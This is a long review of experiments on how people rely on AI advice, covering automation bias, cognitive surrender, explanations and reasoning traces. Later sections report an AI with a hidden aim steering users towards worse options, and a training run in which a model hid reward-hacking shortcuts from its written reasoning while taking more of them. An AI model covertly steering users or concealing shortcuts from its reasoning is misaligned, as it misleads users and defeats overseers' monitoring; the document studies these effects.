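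These results show that training a model on human writing does not by itself make it fail where people fail. The overlap in errors varies greatly between tasks, and some of it occurs because the questions are hard rather than because models and people think alike. The most direct test would compare a deliberately human-like AI with an equally accurate one of a different design, but none of the studies does this.

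### When agreement looks like confirmation

Shared errors are especially harmful when people do not realise that they are shared. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test raises that to 80%. An AI given only the same test result also reports 80%. If she treats its report as independent evidence, she will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and become about 94% confident (16 to 1), even though the AI has given her no new information.

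Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and study its effects in a mathematical model. When the AI and the user have little information in common, the AI's advice helps even a user who makes the mistake. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes that user's decisions worse, and only a stronger AI helps. When the overlap is high, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

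In this model, the overlap is in the information the person and the AI share, not in how they reason. A machine that reasoned nothing like a person would cause the same problem if it relied on the same blood test. The overlap also stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as its sources don't change. A hospital could therefore do more to make an aid independent by giving it different evidence than by making its reasoning less human.

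### How often combinations have succeeded

The best-known summary of the evidence, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These experiments predate today's language models. They provided 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, expressed in standard deviations.

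| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have done better than the two together. The gain for creative tasks was based on only 34 comparisons and could have arisen by chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

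As in the clinical datasets, human-AI combinations did best when people were more accurate than the AI. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI whose own accuracy was 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone. Working with an AI that was also 73% accurate raised this to 69%, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason is that people who are often wrong can correct fewer of the AI's errors and have more opportunities to overrule it when it is right.

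The average also reflects how researchers ran the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Participants who weren't told the right answers had little chance to discover where the AI's errors differed from their own.

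In experiments that offered both explanations and feedback, people and AI together performed 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they performed 0.31 standard deviations worse. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero benefit. None of the papers tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

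Teams of humans and AI models have a better record when a program combines their answers. Yáñez and colleagues collected an answer and a level of confidence from each neuroscientist and each language model. Their program multiplied each vote by its confidence and by a weight learned from earlier cases, then added up the results. A confident expert could therefore outvote a more accurate but less confident model. Adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models, even though the models were more accurate than the humans. When the program left out confidence, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

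Yáñez and colleagues chose models and questions that left only a moderate gap between people and machines, because a far better model would leave people little to contribute. The neuroscientists in their study never saw the models' answers and did not make the final choice. If a hospital used this method, the program would make the decision and the doctor would supply one of its inputs, so the program would no longer be a decision aid.

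## Why people follow wrong advice from AI

A doctor using a decision aid has to respond to the AI's recommendation, whereas she doesn't when a program combines her answer with the AI's. She may accept a wrong recommendation because she doesn't examine it properly. She may also examine it and miss the mistake, perhaps because she doesn't understand how the AI reasons. Human-like AI might help doctors find mistakes when they examine a recommendation, but it might also make them less likely to examine it properly.

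### How people stop checking

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, traced it to people's wish to save mental effort, their belief that machines are better at analysis, and their feeling that the machine shares responsibility for the result. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on attention. They concluded that people monitor a machine less closely when other tasks also need their attention, that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

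Effort matters because a good aid makes most checking look like wasted time. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to check one of the AI's readings, and her checks find 80% of its errors. If the AI gets one scan in ten wrong, she finds an error for about every hour of checking. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, she finds one for about every 104 hours. Checking is worthwhile when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

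Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the harm that catching the error would prevent, and *c* the time and effort the check takes. A missed tumour does so much harm that checking may be worthwhile even when *p* is tiny. But the radiologist has to make that effort with every scan, while the harm is rare and falls on the patient.

A doctor who relies on AI to read a scan can give more attention to other patients, but she needs more than a glance at the scan to check the AI's advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that some people follow wrong recommendations because they check only part of the relevant information. Others see information that contradicts the machine but discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

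A radiologist's trust in an AI grows with each scan it reads correctly. A simple statistical rule from Laplace estimates the chance of an error after *n* correct answers in a row as 1/(*n* + 2), or one in 100 after 98 correct readings. This estimate is reasonable if the next scan resembles the previous ones, but much less reliable if the scan comes from a new machine or a patient with a rare disease. Gonzalez's work on choices from experience suggests that the radiologist will act as if errors were even rarer than they are, unless she has just seen one.

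Skipping checks also distorts the record she learns from. Suppose the AI gets 5% of scans wrong, and she checks a random quarter of them, catching every error in those she checks. She finds errors in 1.25% of all scans. If she counts every unchecked reading as correct, she will believe the AI is almost 99% accurate and see even less reason to check.

The AI's answer can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974. A radiologist who first reads "possible tumour, upper left lung" may ask whether the shadow there looks like a tumour instead of asking what the whole scan shows.

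Finally, she may feel that a mistake would be partly the responsibility of the hospital that bought the software or the company that tested it. A 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supports this explanation, because people whom the researchers held accountable for accuracy relied less on a faulty aid. Knowing that a machine can fail seems to reduce reliance much less. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew their monitor could be wrong, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

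### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

A radiologist who checks every scan carefully still has a problem. She will sometimes disagree with the AI, and she has to work out which of them is wrong. Suppose each scan has two possible readings, she is right 90% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the AI's. In 1,000 scans, she would disagree with it this often:

| AI's error rate | Disagreements in which the AI is wrong | Disagreements in which she is wrong | Chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree |
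|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

She disagrees with the most accurate AI on nine of its ten errors, but also on 99 scans that it reads correctly. If all she knows is that she disagrees, her best policy is to side with the AI every time. She will then be right on 99% of scans but accept all ten of the AI's errors, an overreliance rate of 100%. To do better, she needs to know something about the particular case, such as that the AI has read the wrong patient's scan.

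This helps explain why people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes the problem to how people interact with highly reliable systems.

The rare failures can be severe. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. Accurate predictions from an algorithm improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure, even though the data shown with the prediction did not support it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that averages can hide such failures. For example, an aid that spares 99 patients a short delay but leads to the death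 of the hundredth still improves the outcome in 99% of cases.

### Cognitive surrender

Most of the classic research involved people monitoring machines. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people trying to solve a problem who could ask a chatbot. They call adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a multiplication, and keeps thinking about the rest.

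Shaw and Nave's theory adds AI as System 3 to the common division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. AI can give people more to deliberate about, for example by pointing out a contradiction, or it can supply an answer so quickly that they don't deliberate at all.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with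 a short explanation each time.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to choose anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about one question in seven, is a better measure of the damage.

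This design is relevant to human-like AI because the chatbot made the kind of errors people typically make. Its wrong answer would have felt right to many participants before they thought about it. An AI that shared a doctor's intuitions could mislead her in the same way. But Shaw and Nave didn't include errors that no person would make, so we can't tell from their results whether people would catch those more often.

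The chatbot also made people more confident. People with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone, and participants who had received more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. Some of the extra confidence was justified. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it got roughly 51% of the questions right overall, slightly more than people without it.

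Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments, for a total of 1,372 participants. Time pressure lowered accuracy, but less so when the chatbot was right. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback after each question raised accuracy, and did so more when the chatbot was right. Wrong advice still reduced accuracy under all these conditions. Because participants received the payment and the feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

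People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But none of these measures shows how participants reached their answers. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied the chatbot's answer without thinking, but only the second person surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring can be the best choice when the system is better than the person.

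### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

A doctor who trusts neither her own answer nor the AI's can say she doesn't know, and order another test or ask a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how AI affects that choice. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got them wrong.

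In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had produced earlier. This time, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the third experiment, the researchers reminded them of this before every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared automatically. (The numbering counts the repeated experiment as part of the first.)

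| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI encouraged people to guess and also led them away from right answers. In experiment 3, without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points came from questions people would otherwise have declined, and 17 from questions they would otherwise have got right.

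Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only for people who think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, participants who had AI and stood to lose money were right 17% of the time, but they rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, against 37.7 for those without AI. Answering was reasonable given their confidence, but that confidence was badly mistaken. In experiment 3, the same rule would have cost the average participant with AI about 36 cents over six questions, and the average participant without it about 3 cents.

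Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but did not find this. In experiment 3, payment raised that willingness modestly whether or not people had AI. It also led those with AI to consult it less, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. People with AI could hold back when errors cost them something, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

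Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' behaviour cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model failed, and anyone whose chatbot had usually been right before had some reason to trust this one. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show how people behave when an AI fails without warning, but not how often following AI harms them in ordinary use. Participants could also lose at most 10 cents on a question, so it is unclear whether a doctor would be equally willing to answer with a patient's life at stake.

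### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Experts often face choices on which competent people disagree, whereas films and puzzles have right answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts still make these choices themselves when they give work to an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, here by writing and running code). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data.

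Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to offer a voluntary advice service to all of its farms or close it down. Its board required a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analyst had to estimate the gain, state the uncertainty and make a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the five decisions that the researchers studied:

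| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels of productivity | Changes in productivity over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Close the service | Offer it to all farms |

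A reasonable analyst could have chosen either option. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent was told to make an honest case, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the expected rate would have been 50%, because coin flips determined which option the agent favored. Suppose the agent determined a share *s* of the decisions and the analysts' own preferences determined the rest, matching the coin half the time. Then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86, so *s* is 0.72. This matches the researchers' estimate that the agent's position changed the chance of choosing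 an option by 72 percentage points.

On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But anchoring on the first answer cannot fully explain why analysts followed the agent, because when they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

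The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). One recommendation from each of 50 people is too little data to distinguish between no effect and a large one. The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly. Suppose the service raised productivity by 5% on enrolled farms but by only 2% across all members. An analyst who had followed the agent on which farms to cover would already have an estimate above or below the board's threshold. In an analysis not planned in advance, the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

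Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully reveal its influence. The analysts understood the agent's reasons well enough to repeat them, so not understanding the agent cannot be the main explanation here. They may have stopped looking for other reasons, or the agent may have persuaded them.

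### When no answer is correct

Both options were defensible, so it would be misleading to say that these analysts overrelied on the agent. Neither always following its advice nor always rejecting it would have been an error. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual measures of reliance require a correct answer. They instead measured the agent's influence by comparing what people chose when it favoured one option with what they chose when it favoured the other.

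An agent's influence can still do harm by making people's judgements less independent. Suppose the cooperative hires two analysts to check each other, and each is equally likely to prefer either option. Working alone, they would agree on half of the decisions. If both used the same agent and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on 76%. The board might take this agreement as support for the analysis, although much of it would come from the agent. KIberblick reports that an agent with no instructions to take a side chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so the effect could be widespread.

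An ordinary agent would probably influence its users less than the one in this trial, which had instructions to argue for one side. The trial used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third of them had two years' experience or less in data analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

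The trial also did not include a human adviser. A confident colleague who always spoke first might have been just as influential. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. But studies of advice-taking typically ask people for their own estimate first, so they are a poor comparison for an agent that usually spoke before the analyst had taken a position.

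The agent also seems to have been useful. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips determined what the agent favoured, not who had an agent, so they don't support this comparison. Still, an analyst who refused all help in order to stay independent might do worse work.

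It is unclear whether expertise protects people from wrong advice. IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science test with an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less.

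Someone with worse intentions could use an AI to exploit the same habits. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about purchases or personal problems. Each problem had four options, one designed to be the best. When the AI had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. More than three-quarters of the participants still called the AI helpful.

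### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice they should follow. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect but make allowances for one another. Manzey and colleagues similarly found that a machine's failures affected its users more than its successes did.

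Luck in the first cases may decide whether a person trusts an aid too little or too much. An aid that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one error in its first 20 cases, so a radiologist who gives up on it after one error will probably do so early. If the aid is right 99.9% of the time, about nine in ten users will see no error in their first 100 cases, and they will have had no practice at noticing one.

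The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overruled it when it was confident. The kind of advice may matter too. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) concerns people who wrongly dismiss an AI's confident accusations. People may feel more responsible for the consequences of acting on an accusation than of ignoring it, so a sense of responsibility could make them rely on AI too little as well as keep them from relying on it too much.

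The studies may differ partly because people saw the answers in a different order. In the clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and then kept most of their own wrong answers even when the AI was right. In the film experiments, people could see the AI's answer before giving their own, and they rarely declined to answer and rarely answered correctly. Both results would make sense if people tend to keep whichever answer they reach first. But the clinicians were also trained for the task, while few people remember what vehicle a film character drove. And the analysts dropped their own position 60% of the time when Claude disagreed, so people do not always keep an opinion they formed first.

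## Whether human-like explanations and manner improve judgement

When a radiologist disagrees with an AI about a scan, an explanation might help her tell which of them is wrong. If the AI reports a tumour because a shadow has ragged edges, she can check the edges. Supporters of human-like explanations hope that people will spot bad reasons when they are given in familiar terms. The worry is that language models also write fluent reasons for wrong answers, so the explanation would persuade her whether or not the AI was right.

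How much she can learn from a convincing explanation depends on how often wrong answers come with one. By Bayes' rule:

odds that the answer is right, given a convincing explanation = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation) / (share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right answers come with a convincing explanation. If only 30% of its wrong answers do, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 92%. If 85% of its wrong answers do, the chance rises only to 81%. In the second case, a radiologist who became much more confident because of the explanation would be mistaken, even if everything in it were true.

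An explanation can also affect whether she checks the scan at all. If it shows her where to look and cuts a check from five minutes to one, she will find errors five times as fast. But if it also makes her think errors are a fifth as common as they are, she will see no more reason to check than before.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then made 40 of their own. For the first 20, they saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which represented what an interviewer learns in person. This rating counted for more than either of the others. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had it, and the researchers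 told participants this.

Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Before the recommendation appeared, a third of them saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw either one line of reasoning or three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
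|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues measured trust as agreement with the AI. Participants who saw reasoning agreed more, even though they had already made their own decision and knew what the AI lacked. The length of the reasoning made no reliable difference.

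"Crowds out" is a strong description of this result, because people who saw the reasoning still gained at least 15 points from the personality rating. Their gains may also have been smaller partly because they started from a higher score. According to Chen and colleagues, showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information, which left less room for improvement later.

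Even so, the experiment shows a limit to checking an AI's reasons. An argument based on education and experience can be sound at every step and still lead to the wrong candidate. Similarly, a doctor may find no bad step in a careful case for sending a patient home, because the problem is that the AI has no information about how ill the patient looks.

### How reasoning traces affect performance and confidence

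*Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of showing a reasoning trace. Its 559 participants each answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten questions in every group.

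| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Correct answers participants thought they had given | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their results. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)² across questions, where *c* is the participant's confidence from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. All three groups did worse than that on average, mainly because they were too confident.

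Traces did not improve performance, and summaries did not help people judge how well they had done, although Fernandes and colleagues had predicted both. The summaries raised trust without improving performance, and people's estimates of their own scores had almost no relation to their actual scores in any group.

The poor result for full traces is harder to interpret. The other two groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b instead. The researchers chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the smaller model may have written less helpful reasoning. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer, which could have affected scores. The comparison between summaries and answers alone avoids both problems, because those groups used the same model and saw its answer without pressing a button.

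### Screening proposals with written rationales

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to an innovation challenge. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes 72 of the screeners as experts and the other 156 as non-experts. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject each entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

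Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the choice it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. The AI's rationales made screeners follow it more, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendation. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales led screeners to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

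Accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI with rationales was better than no AI. The 2025 paper reports that AI recommendations improved screening with or without rationales. A 2026 version, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. In both versions, the rationales added nothing to the quality of decisions, which was measured by agreement with a panel of experts because nobody yet knows which proposals will succeed.

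An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), separated objective criteria from subjective ones that depended on personal judgement. Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on the subjective criteria when it gave a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference overall on the objective criteria. When the AI marked an entry as failing an objective criterion, however, screeners who examined its advice more closely overruled it more often, particularly if they had a rationale. Rationales may therefore be most persuasive when people have little to check them against.

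### When explanations help people catch errors

The best direct evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A person can follow a path marked on a hard maze much faster than they can solve the maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They did not help when participants could just as easily solve the maze themselves, or when the explanation took too much effort to use. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as you would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

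There is no such shortcut for predictions about people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw the relevant facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a written explanation. Participants learned whether they were right after each of their 20 decisions.

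Explanations had no reliable effect on accuracy. People who read a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI more than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. For example, an explanation might have said that a student would fail because of frequent absences. The participant could already see the absences, and the explanation would not show whether this student was an exception.

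Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the same kind of help worked on one task but not another. They gave 80 people LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5 and chose the questions so that the advice was right on six out of ten.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
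|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the AI-written explanations, people followed more of the good advice and recovered from more of the bad. Explanations written by human experts helped less, so the benefit cannot have come simply from giving reasons as a person would. The AI-written explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles, where participants had to find the missing picture in a grid. Participants who saw them recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance.

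One possible reason is that some explanations take more effort to check than others. A reader can compare an explanation of an LSAT answer with the passage on the page, but someone checking a verbal account of a visual puzzle has to study the whole grid again. Cohen and colleagues did not vary this effort, so their experiments cannot confirm the idea.

Their LSAT result also conflicts with that of Fernandes and colleagues, who tested similar questions with more than nine times as many people in each group and found no benefit from summaries. In the smaller study, participants who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, below the AI's 60%, because they rejected much of its good advice. The corresponding group in the larger study had already beaten the chatbot, so it had less to gain from being persuaded. The smaller study's large effects are uncertain because it had only 20 people in each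 group.

Explanations can also help and harm the same person at once. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with help from an AI. Some participants also saw which features had most influenced the AI's estimate. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with abandoning fewer right answers for the AI's wrong ones. But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with following more bad advice. The researchers measured perceived competence and responsibility but didn't manipulate them, so these may not have caused people to follow the bad advice.

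Flaws in an explanation can help readers notice that an answer is wrong. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model provided sources. This may matter for the hiring experiment, because Chen and colleagues showed participants a tidied version of the AI's reasoning, and tidying could have removed any contradictions that would have warned them.

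### Whether the reasons produced the answer

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a marked path leads to the exit of a maze, the answer is right however the AI found it. Faithfulness matters more when the stated reasons do not show whether the answer is right, and the reader uses them to judge whether the AI works sensibly. If an AI relied on the type of scanner, as in the earlier example, but its explanation mentioned only ragged edges, the radiologist might find the edges slightly ragged and agree, with no chance to notice that the answer was based on the scanner.

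A reasoning trace can leave out factors that influenced the model's answer, even though the model produces it while working towards the answer rather than afterwards. In a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint, its traces mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Many users also see only a summary of the trace, which may leave out still more.

Training can make these omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it by no longer mentioning shortcuts, even if it still took them.

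According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

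As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 1,260 at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of them in its traces at the start and about 801 at the end. Someone who relied on the traces would think shortcuts had become about 10% less common, while the number left out had risen from 112 to about 459.

Developers of a medical AI could face a similar problem if they rewarded it for reasoning that doctors approved of. The AI might learn to reason that way, or only to write as if it did. Keswani and colleagues' survey suggests that many people want human-like reasoning in high-stakes decisions, which gives developers an incentive to reward the appearance of it. Google's run concerned shortcuts rather than human-like reasons, so it shows that a gap between written and actual reasoning can arise, but not how large the gap would be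 in a medical system.

### First person, voice and expressed doubt

To test whether a human-like manner affects judgement, researchers have to change how an AI gives its advice without changing the advice. In a 2024 experiment, the linguist Michelle Cohn and colleagues gave 2,165 people in the United States answers from an imitation language model, either as text or as text with speech. The model called itself either "I" or "the system". In another 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. The search engine expressed doubt to some participants in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and to others impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

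| Change in manner | Trust | Following advice | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech added to text | Higher | Not measured | Not measured |
| "I" instead of "the system" | Higher in one context only | Not measured | Not measured |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| "It's not clear, but..." | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |

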